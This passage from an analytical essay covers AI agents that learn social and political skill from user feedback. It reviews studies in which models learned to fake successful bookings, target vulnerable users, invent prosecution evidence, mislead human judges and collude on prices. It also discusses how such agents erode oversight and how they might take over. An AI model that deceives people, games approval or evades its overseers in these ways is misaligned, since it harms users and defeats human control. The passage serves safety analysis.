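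The A/B test was a poor check on this kind of learning because it relied on the same judgement that had shaped the model. People who give flattery a thumbs-up are also likely to prefer the more flattering of two versions.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). An update in October 2025, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent.

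OpenAI kept learning from users. GPT-5 included a router, which decides which of several models should answer a message, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as when people switched models and which responses they preferred. A router has far less room to manipulate people than a model that writes the replies.

### Learning to target the vulnerable

The evidence of manipulation that looks deliberate comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from users played by other models. In each round, the model talked to these users, the researchers selected conversations with especially high or low ratings, and training made replies like those in the highly rated conversations more likely.

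In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and rated the model poorly when it admitted it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. In a third, it left out the drawbacks of a harmful choice, such as taking up smoking.

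The most disturbing result came when the model played a therapist-like role. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rated the model highly for giving it. The researchers gradually reduced the share of these users to 2 per cent, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give sound advice to nearly everyone and to encourage the harmful habits of the 2 per cent. It identified them from background information about each user, and could do so even when that information did not describe anyone as gullible.

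A made-up example shows why training leads there. Suppose that 98 per cent of users rate sound advice at 0.7 and encouragement at 0.2, while the vulnerable 2 per cent rate sound advice at 0.3 and encouragement at 0.9. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.692. If it encourages everyone, it averages only 0.214. It scores highest, at 0.704, if it encourages only the vulnerable users. A company that ran an A/B test would see a slight rise in satisfaction and no sign of harm.

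Standard safety tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language on the trained models, and the scores were often no worse than before training. The model that targeted only 2 per cent of users scored the same as it had before training.

Some remedies made matters worse. When the researchers made ordinary safety examples up to three-quarters of the training data, the harmful behaviour hardly fell, but the models did better on the safety tests. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model just switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second model was less likely to classify that as harmful.

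The obvious objection to this study is that all its users were simulated. The researchers concede that some were unrealistic, particularly those who made a harmful choice and were then reliably happy with it. They reply that a model needs only a few real people to give this kind of feedback. That seems right, given what Meta and OpenAI found about thumbs-up ratings, but it leaves open how easily a model could recognise those people from an ordinary conversation.

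### Do larger models do the same?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of these settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users were vulnerable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the vulnerable users than the others, and recorded the largest gap during training.

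In the therapy setting, larger models tended to have smaller gaps. The rank correlation between size and gap, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.84. Larger models tended to do worse, with larger gaps, when users asked for advice about a harmful choice (0.81) and when they asked political questions (0.72).

The therapy setting described users' vulnerability outright, but in the other two the model had to infer it from how a person wrote. Larger models may be better at this. Further experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to differences like this between the settings, including whether the model was playing a therapist. All the models were small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for the largest ones.

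Models could also get high ratings without manipulation, because simulated users rewarded a pleasant tone and advice that fitted their circumstances. In the therapy setting, the larger models earned high ratings with much less harm. How easily a model learns harmful behavior seems to depend partly on the training method. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from replies it was already fairly likely to write, and its earlier safety training gave it some protection.

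Williams and colleagues report that they compared 160 conversations with different users and kept the ten highest-rated and the ten lowest-rated. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, about three of the 160 conversations will be with vulnerable users. If the model encourages all three and gets top ratings, those conversations will be three of the ten good examples in that round. Selecting the best results from a large population therefore tends to pick out the people who are easiest to exploit.

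### Sales, votes and engagement

There is more to gain from deception in sales or politics than in earning a chatbot good ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write messages like the ones the majority chose. In one version of the method, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message.

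The best-known results are a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model. The first two results each combine a gain from one training run with an increase in deception from another. The table gives matched figures for the version of the method that used the audience's thoughts. In the table, deception means the share of messages that a GPT-4o judge flagged.

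| Task | Model | Share won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

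Deception rose in five of the six cases, though mostly from a low base. The sales results are weak. Llama's rate of deceptive pitches rose by about three per thousand, but the judge's count for the untrained model varied by more than that when it checked the same pitches three times. Qwen barely improved at selling. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by far more than variation in the judge's counts could explain, but Llama gained engagement while its disinformation fell.

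El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches again became more common, as did populist campaign language, which the researchers count as a harm. Election disinformation did not change on average. How much deception a model learns therefore depends partly on the audience it is trained to please, so training with an unrepresentative simulated audience could produce more or less deception than training with real people.

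In one part of the experiment, real people compared pairs of product descriptions by Llama. They chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly its share with the simulated audience. So a model can learn from simulated customers to write descriptions that real people prefer, which is further evidence that it doesn't need live practice for simple persuasion. But nobody bought anything. One of the trained models claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the original product description never mentioned. A customer who opened the parcel might find out and complain, but the training didn't include that kind of reaction.

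A newer paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), gives clearer evidence of the same pattern. The researchers had models act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each model got a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror, and its reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Because the list was fixed, the researchers could identify invented evidence more reliably than in an open debate.

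The stubborn juror started at a probability of 10 per cent. The smaller of the two main models raised this by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards, while the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. At the end of training, nearly all cases with a stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73 per cent of those with a neutral one. The trained models also invented more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which they had not practised.

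The models made some of these false claims in error. As training went on, they got worse at recognising invented claims as false, even when the researchers asked about them outside the argument. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so the models did not need to invent evidence to win, but the reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. Wei and colleagues got a better balance of persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on honest methods, some honest examples and a penalty for dishonest methods than they got from any single remedy.

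No defence lawyer was present to object. A false claim works much better when nobody present has a reason to check it, but most negotiations and nearly all political contests include someone with a reason to check.

### From single replies to alliances

All these systems learned from reactions that came quickly, usually to a single reply. Meta's reinforcement learning adjusted only the last message in a fixed conversation. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on one or two exchanges. They tried as many as ten, but training became unstable and the models did not become much more harmful than with short conversations. The longest wait for a result was Meta's seven-day A/B test.

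Coalition building gives much slower feedback. The hospitals' purchasing agent, while seeking support for a shared infusion pump, might make a careless promise to one department in the second month. Another department might hear about it in the fourth, and several might abandon the plan in the fifth as a result. The systems in these studies never had to keep a promise or win back someone they had let down. Like the players in the games described earlier, they also could not change the rules.

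Their results could therefore overstate or understate the risk. Long relationships might make an agent more honest, because its reputation would matter more, or they might teach it which lies people don't discover. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long interactions improve, but nobody has tested this with real people who remember how the agent treated them before.

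## Why learned social skill weakens human oversight

The hospitals have several checks on their purchasing agent. Its developer tested it before release, the manager approves each deal, other staff can read its messages, and the manager knows from experience what a good contract looks like. An agent that learns from the people it deals with can weaken all of these checks, even if it isn't trying to escape them.

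### Tests that no longer describe the agent

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers normally freeze a model before evaluating it, so the findings describe the model that people later use. If the model keeps learning after release, the findings describe an earlier version and become less reliable the more the model learns.

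The Initiative gives the example of a programming assistant that refuses requests that look like hacking. Some users object, and they usually have a legitimate reason for asking. An assistant that learns from users' satisfaction will gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

The purchasing agent could change in the same way. Suppose testers found in January that it would not tell one supplier what another charges. During the year, hospital staff often object when the agent withholds figures they are usually entitled to see, and the agent learns to give way when someone objects. In October a supplier's salesman objects when the agent withholds a rival's prices, and the agent sends him the rival's price list.

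*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that developers lose a "last-mover advantage" when agents keep learning in use. At present, safety measures come last, so no later learning can undo them. Learning in use can undo them, and can also teach an agent what its developer tried to keep from it. For example, a developer might leave material about deception out of the training data, but the agent could learn much the same from how suppliers react to its offers. The post compares this to human careers, in which people who work in sales or negotiation often get better at manipulating others.

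Testing the agent again during the year would help, but it is harder than the original test. Cursor's training loop, described earlier, produces a new version about every five hours, so a two-week evaluation would end about 67 versions later. An agent that writes notes is hard to test for a different reason. To learn before release how it will behave after a year, testers must give it a realistic year of notes. The LessWrong post, following the researcher Alex Mallen, argues that testers could invent a memory of the right size but would struggle to reproduce the chains of events in a real one. For example, the purchasing agent's bluff in March might make a supplier wary, so the agent tries another approach in May, which brings a second supplier into the talks.

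The best reply is that this problem is still small. In January 2026 the Initiative conceded that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models, and thought it was some way off. It was writing only about changes to weights. If an agent learns through notes instead, the hospitals can delete the notes and restore the agent that the testers examined. The LessWrong post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be enough for agents whose learning is limited and stored as text. But Cursor's loop shows that companies now update the weights of models already in use, though Cursor checks each new version before release.

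A test result showing that an agent lacks a dangerous ability can go out of date sooner than one showing that it has the ability, because the agent may learn it after the test. An agent that could bargain as well as business students in January will probably still be able to in December, so that finding remains useful. The problem is therefore worst for coalition building and political manoeuvring, where a new agent may do badly on the tests and have the most left to learn.

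### The manager is one of the people the agent learns from

The agent deals with the purchasing manager more often than with any supplier, and the manager's decisions are among the quickest and clearest feedback it gets. It can therefore learn what gets a proposal approved the same way it learns what gets a contract signed.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposals the agent makes are bad for the hospitals. At first, the manager catches 16 of these and approves the other 84, including 4 bad ones. A year later, the agent still makes 20 bad proposals per 100, but the manager catches only 10. Approvals have risen from 84 to 90, which looks like better work, but the number of bad proposals approved has risen from 4 to 10.

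Approvals could also have reached 90 per 100 because the agent's proposals had improved. This would happen if the manager still caught 80 per cent of bad proposals and the agent made an average of 12.5 bad proposals per 100.

| | Bad proposals per 100 | Share of them the manager catches | Approvals | Bad deals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 80% | 84 | 4 |
| After the proposals improve | 12.5 | 80% | 90 | 2.5 |
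| After the presentation improves | 20 | 50% | 90 | 10 |

If b is the share of proposals that are bad and c is the share of bad proposals that the manager catches, the approval rate is 1 − bc, assuming that the manager never rejects a good proposal. Training on approval rewards anything that lowers b or c. At the start, lowering b by one percentage point raises the approval rate by 0.8 points, while lowering c by one point raises it by 0.2. But finding a better deal can take weeks of talks with suppliers, while rewriting a summary so that the manager misses a bad one takes seconds. The reward for better work also shrinks as the manager catches fewer bad proposals. When c has fallen to 50 per cent, lowering b by one point raises the approval rate by only 0.5 points, and if c fell to zero, lowering b would not raise it at all.

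An agent can weaken oversight without intending to deceive anyone. If it repeats whatever wins approval, it may settle on the one-page summaries mentioned earlier, and the approvals don't show whether people accept those summaries because they are clearer or because they leave out the risks.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that ordinary training can lead a model to mislead real people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually rewards a model for answers that a second model predicts people will like. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge each answer within three minutes and each program within ten, and paid them more for judging correctly.

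Training raised the share of answers that people accepted by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward, and the share of programs they accepted by 14.3 points. The share that was correct barely changed. With one of the question-answering rewards, people accepted 41.0 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 per cent afterwards. People's overall error rate in judging answers rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing, since each question had two possible answers.

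The models had learned to produce work that would pass the checks people usually make. The question-answering model selected or invented evidence for its wrong answers. In the programming task, a pilot study had shown that people usually tried a program on a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and the programs were also more difficult to read. Similarly, a purchasing agent could learn to put every problem on the second page of its reports if its manager reads only the first page.

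These models were small and are now old, and people with more time would have caught more errors. But the models never interacted with the people who judged them. An agent that sends the same manager 400 proposals a year could learn that manager's habits.

The best reply to the approval problem is that the hospitals see how deals turn out, as well as which ones are approved. In a year with 400 proposals, bad deals would rise from 16 to 40, and the hospitals would notice pumps that break or deliveries that never arrive. The manager would learn from these failures and start checking different things. This reply is good when bad deals fail visibly, but weaker when they mean paying 4 per cent more than necessary, because the hospitals may never find out. The agent also learns faster than the manager, since an approval arrives within a day or so and the problems with a bad contract may take a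 year to appear.

The hospitals could instead have another AI model check the proposals, but *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that every model tested could get overseer models to switch from rejection to approval.

### Messages that look innocent one at a time

A reviewer who sees only the message "We need an answer by Thursday or we may have to look elsewhere" cannot tell whether it is fair or closer to manipulation. Buyers often write such things, and the message is fair if the hospitals have another supplier in mind. It is closer to manipulation if they don't and the agent sends such messages mainly to young sales staff who fear losing the account.

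Exploitation can develop over months. In March, a sales representative might tell the agent that a bad quarter would cost him his bonus. In June, the agent asks how his year is going. In September, it sets a deadline two days before the quarter ends. Each message would pass a check for threats, lies or rudeness. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the same weakness in checks on chatbots, which can approve replies one by one and miss that the system is later exploiting what a user told it.

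Reviewing a random sample of conversations does not solve this. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model behaved harmfully only towards the 2 per cent of users who were vulnerable. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations from such a system would see one with a vulnerable user on average, and would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none. The harmful replies in that experiment looked harmful, but the message about Thursday does not, so a reviewer could read it and still miss the problem.

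Perhaps no single party can see the whole pattern. The hospitals can read their own agent's emails, but not what it writes for other customers. A supplier sees only its own side. Even the company that provides the model may lack a complete view. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that when customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the company has no reliable way to connect separate requests into one piece of work. It could analyse about a million individual actions by these agents, but not how they fitted together over time. For its own programming agent, it could follow whole sessions.

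Contracts can also keep prices secret. The GAO, which audits spending for the US Congress, reported in 2012 that agreements to buy implants such as pacemakers and artificial joints often barred hospitals from revealing the prices to third parties. A hospital checking whether its agent got a good deal may therefore have no other hospital's prices to compare.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that warning signs may appear only when someone combines many observations. This suggests that the best response is to look for patterns instead of individual bad messages. Competition authorities already do this. The OECD (2025) says that suppliers who rig bids for public contracts typically collude in secret, so it advises purchasing officials to look for unusual patterns in bids and prices.

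The same approach would work for the agent's habit of sending deals for approval late on Fridays. If it sends 40 per cent of its deals on Fridays, rather than the 20 per cent expected from an even spread over the working week, a reviewer needs about 36 deals to detect the difference by the usual standards. The agent produces that many in about five weeks. But the reviewer must first think to check the day of the week. Patterns that involve only one person also take much longer to detect. A supplier that signs four contracts a year would take nine years to reach 36 deals.

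Slow influence may also be weaker than people fear. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested had no detectable effect in any of seven weekly surveys during the experiment, and the estimates showed no clear growth over time. This is somewhat reassuring about gradual persuasion by a system with fixed instructions, but less so about an agent that learns which deadlines work on which people and can affect prices without changing anyone's opinion.

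### Overseers who lose practice

The manager learned to spot bad deals through years of negotiating, and that practice stops once the agent does the negotiating. In the approval example, the manager could go from catching 16 bad proposals to catching 10, even if the agent doesn't change.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight needs. They build on an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare occasion when the system needs help. Agents also produce plans and actions faster than people can review them, and people who face repeated approval requests stop reading closely.

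Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could feed back into training. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less likely to look closely. The loss of practice and the approval problem would then make each other worse. They present this loop as a possibility, and nobody seems to have measured it in a working system.

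Dependence on the agent also weakens oversight. After three years, much of what the hospitals know about their suppliers is in the agent's notes. The manager can still reject a deal, but someone then has to negotiate a better one, and the staff who used to do this have left or are out of practice. This gives the manager a reason to accept a proposal that seems only slightly wrong.

The evidence that people lose skill in this way is mixed, even in medicine, where researchers have measured it directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months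 after it came into routine use. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors may have lost skill, but a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one sizeable growth in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after the researchers took it away, a difference small enough to be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, and afterwards did about as well as before, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The result for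 this group is less certain because some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase.

The doctors in both countries still held the camera and searched for growths themselves. The purchasing manager gives up negotiating, and so has much less chance to stay in practice. The medical studies may therefore understate the problem for someone who only approves an agent's work.

The best counter-evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent let it work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users who had completed around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to interrupting the agent as it works, which may be at least as good a way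 of supervising it.

Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to check because people can run it and see whether it works. A manager can't check a contract this way. Judging whether the price is good requires a sense of what the supplier would have accepted, which people get mainly by negotiating.

### Where experts expect oversight to weaken

The most thorough survey of these problems is *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on earlier research, their own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and other organisations. They identified more than twenty ways people could lose the ability to audit AI systems, monitor them, or investigate what went wrong. Their ratings of likelihood and severity apply to the period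 before AI fully automates AI research.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report summary, says that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems. The concern is that these methods depend on features that future systems may not have. For example, models now do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and they have a limited ability to behave differently when they recognise a test. UK AISI warns that developers don't routinely track many of these features, so some could disappear without anyone noticing.

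Current agents mostly store memories as text. Later agents might store them as lists of numbers that people cannot read, or keep changing their weights between sessions. According to the report, either change would make it harder for the hospitals to find out what their agent had learned about people.

The report's comments on monitoring actions apply even more directly to social skill. An overseer who can see an agent's actions but not its reasoning has a basic safeguard when harmful actions are obviously incriminating, as deleting a database is. Asking a supplier for an answer by Thursday is not obviously incriminating. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm, but these measures seem likely to work less well for negotiation than for databases. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor lists detecting diffuse patterns among the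 areas researchers have neglected.

The report collects informed judgements about AI systems in general and does not measure a decline in oversight. But it supports the view that learning during deployment adds to pressures on oversight that would exist anyway. A model that can recognise a test is already hard to evaluate, and an agent that has dealt with real suppliers for a year may more easily tell that the suppliers in a test are not real.

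### Does memory make an agent easier to inspect?

An agent's memory can also help its overseers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that logs and written reasoning can make AI research easier to audit when AI systems do it than when people do. Employers can also monitor an agent continuously, which few employees would accept. According to the LessWrong post, if an agent stores its memories in ordinary language, a monitor can see what the agent knows as well as what it is doing. One commenter suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may be harder to fake than what it tells people.

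A human negotiator who has learned to frighten young sales staff won't have written the method down, and will take it to the next job. If the purchasing agent has learned the same method, its notes may describe it, and the hospitals can delete those notes.

But the hospitals could also have used an agent that forgets everything after each task. An agent that keeps notes has more opportunity to change, so the hospitals have more to inspect. Notes are much better for oversight than changes to weights and probably worse than no lasting memory, though an agent without lasting memory would also be worse at its job.

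The benefit also depends on the notes containing the lesson in a recognisable form. If the developer trains on approvals, or keeps the version that gets the most, the agent can change without writing anything down. And if reviewers delete notes they dislike, the agent may learn which notes survive. The LessWrong post warns of the same problem with automated monitors, because an agent that sees and learns from a monitor's scores is in effect training to get past the monitor. A reviewer would probably delete a note that the manager never reads the second page, but keep the harmless-looking "Main points on page one", which lets the agent keep putting the risks on page two.

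## How learned social skill could lead to a catastrophe

If the hospitals' purchasing agent learns to get bad deals past its manager, the hospitals lose money, but they can still replace the agent. A catastrophe would be much larger and would last, for example if a country's people could no longer choose their government, or if nobody could correct or switch off the AI systems that everyone depends on. The argument that learned social skill could lead there has five premises:

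1. Some agents reach a high level of political skill while in use.
2. Some of them use it against the people they serve, or for a few people who control them.
3. They deal with people whose decisions matter, such as ministers, generals and the heads of AI companies.
4. Institutions do not respond in time.
5. The result is hard to reverse.

All five premises have to hold, so the conclusion can be unlikely even if each one is plausible. If each had a 50 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each it would be 33 per cent, and at 20 per cent each about 1 in 3,000. Nobody has good estimates for these numbers, but the arithmetic helps explain why people who disagree only moderately about each step can disagree enormously about the chance of all five. The third and fourth premises are also more likely if the first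 is true, because a politically skilled agent would find it easier to reach ministers and to delay a response.

### Three routes

Agents could gain power themselves, a few people could use agents to take it, or institutions could come to depend on agents so heavily that nobody was really in charge.

Agents could take over without violence. Copies of one model might advise a regulator, the minister responsible for AI and the company that runs the model. If plausible advice kept persuading all three to put off limits on agents for another year, the agents would have gained influence over everyone able to stop them.

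A takeover by a small group still needs people to carry it out. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could weaken civilian control of the state, points out that AI systems can contribute to a coup but cannot make an event a coup by coordinating alone. It draws on research by Singh, who treats coups as a problem of coordination within armed forces. Whether a unit obeys depends partly on who seems to be in control and whom it expects others to support. The purchasing agent faces a similar coalition problem with its surgeons. Democracies now weaken less often through coups than through elected leaders who gradually expand the powers of their office. That takes votes, appointments and rule changes, and a politically skilled agent could help with all of them.

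Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without anyone trying to take it. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police, and that this need weakens as AI replaces people. They compare this to what happens in states funded mainly by oil, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

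Agents that broker agreements would create another kind of dependence. After ten years, the hospitals' contracts might rest on thousands of bargains between their agent and the suppliers' agents, with each concession tied to several others. The hospitals could still cancel any contract, but no member of staff would know which other agreements would fail as a result. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in government, where politicians would still make the decisions but would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

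Gradual dependence doesn't require the second premise. The agents don't have to turn against anyone, as long as organisations that let agents settle things outcompete those that don't. Its weak point is that it assumes uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes in a critique of such scenarios.

### Whether agents become skilled enough

Agents already do well in short negotiations and single conversations, but alliances that last for months remain almost untested. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, predicted this kind of gap. Persuasion takes minutes and produces plenty of feedback, so it suits machine learning, whereas planning over months or years does not.

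Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Politics is open-ended in the same way, because an agent can't test in advance whether an alliance will hold. But Kapoor et al. also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, so the gap is a stronger reason to doubt the first premise now than over the next ten years.

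An agent might also achieve a lot politically with only moderate skill. Much political work is knowing who is undecided, finding out what they want and answering them the same day. A human organiser can do this for perhaps twenty people, while copies of an agent could do it for every member of a parliament at once.

### How an agent's goals might change in use

For a takeover by a small group, the second premise requires only people with bad intentions and agents that obey them. For a takeover by agents, it requires some agents to start pursuing goals that nobody gave them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the LessWrong post discussed earlier, describes three ways this could happen after release.

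One way this could happen is through the rewards of the job. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an agent that learns from its work after release is in effect still being trained, and the only objective is to do the job well. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. It also cites research in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had done it. Jobs whose results take weeks to arrive may push an agent further, towards choosing actions by their distant consequences.

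At first this produces only a bad habit, such as pressing nervous sales staff, which is far from a plan to take over a country. The larger worry is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Researchers keep finding new triggers for this, so a developer can't easily predict which jobs are safe to learn from. Agents can also become less safe without any training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that this happened as agents accumulated memories, and that some started to follow simple rules that had gone with high ratings in the past. In one experiment, an agent's safety held steady for many rounds and then collapsed at round 60.

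An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. In one version of this, which the philosopher and AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The purchasing agent has instructions to save money, deal fairly with suppliers and respect the manager's decisions, and these sometimes conflict. It might conclude that all three are ways of helping patients, and write that down. It could then treat a manager who rejects a cheap contract as an obstacle to patient care. If the agents share a memory, other copies can read the conclusion too.

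Researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way. An agent can think hard about how to get a cheaper pump without asking whether cheap pumps are worth having. But the LessWrong post argues that working out how to reach a goal often involves questioning the smaller goals along the way, and that this habit may spread to the larger ones. Developers may also encourage such reflection. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on its core values and come to endorse them. Reflection could improve or worsen an agent's values, so it seems a weaker reason for alarm than the rewards of the job.

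Goals could also spread from one agent to another through shared memory. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 leading models in 20 scenarios. In each scenario, one agent received a bad goal that it could not act on at the time. A later agent with no such goal then read whatever the first had left in memory and did an unrelated task.

In one scenario, the first agent considered a folder dangerous but had no permission to delete files. It left a note, and the later agent, which had permission, deleted the team's only copy of its operating instructions. Across all scenarios, the later agent carried out the first agent's goal in 58 per cent of runs when the researchers had stated the goal outright, and in 18 per cent when they had described only what the first agent cared about. Some goals persisted through 100 sessions of unrelated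 work.

These figures show how well a bad goal can spread, but not how often one appears. Das and colleagues had to create the bad goals with prompts, because current models do not generally pursue them.

The researcher Alex Mallen argues that the goals most likely to spread are those that give an agent a reason to influence other agents. A small difference in monthly growth would be enough. If a shared memory holds 100 copies of an ordinary note and loses 10 per cent of them each month, 28 remain after a year. If the note included a request to pass it on, and the number of copies therefore grew by 20 per cent a month, there would be almost 900. Something like this has already happened through people. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that persuade users to post text online that others can use to call up the same persona.

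There are good reasons to doubt that goals will drift far in practice. If an agent's lessons are short and in plain language, people can read them and delete the bad ones. A developer that updates an agent's weights could include some training in good character with every update. According to the LessWrong post, companies are somewhat unlikely to sell agents that can change without limit in ways nobody can read, but open-source versions are likely once the technology is common. Competition from those versions could make the companies less careful.

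### What groups of agents do

A takeover by agents would probably need many copies to act together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some evidence of how groups of agents behave, though its agents dealt with each other and not with people.

Anthropic found that copies of a model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents began work on a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no private channel, they watched a public list and matched each other's prices to the penny. If the hospitals' suppliers all used the same model to set prices, the hospitals could pay more even though no supplier had proposed a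 deal to another.

In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking each other out and disguising their own code. With Mythos 5, the newest model in the comparison, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

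Some of the Mythos 5 truces involved politics. In one, the agents agreed to a contest between their three versions, and one agent looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. It reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". It won, and the losing agents gave up on what their users had asked for. This is a small example of Riker's "heresthetic". The fixed rules of Diplomacy and the negotiation games ruled out this kind of manoeuvre. But the losers were copies of the same model and conceded gracefully, which human rivals might not do.

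Agents have also worked together outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a case in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

There is now evidence that copies of an agent might coordinate without instructions, but it is much less clear whether they could keep a plan going for years. Because they think alike, they also make the same mistakes. In another of Anthropic's games, the agents all betrayed each other at the same time, and all lost as a result.

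### Influence over people whose decisions matter

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book Superintelligence is an early source for the fear that AI could gain power by influencing people. It lists social manipulation among six abilities that could give an AI system a decisive advantage. A system that excelled at manipulation could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it or persuade states to adopt a policy. Bostrom was writing about a system far more intelligent than people, but newer versions of the argument require only an AI adviser that people have good reason to trust.

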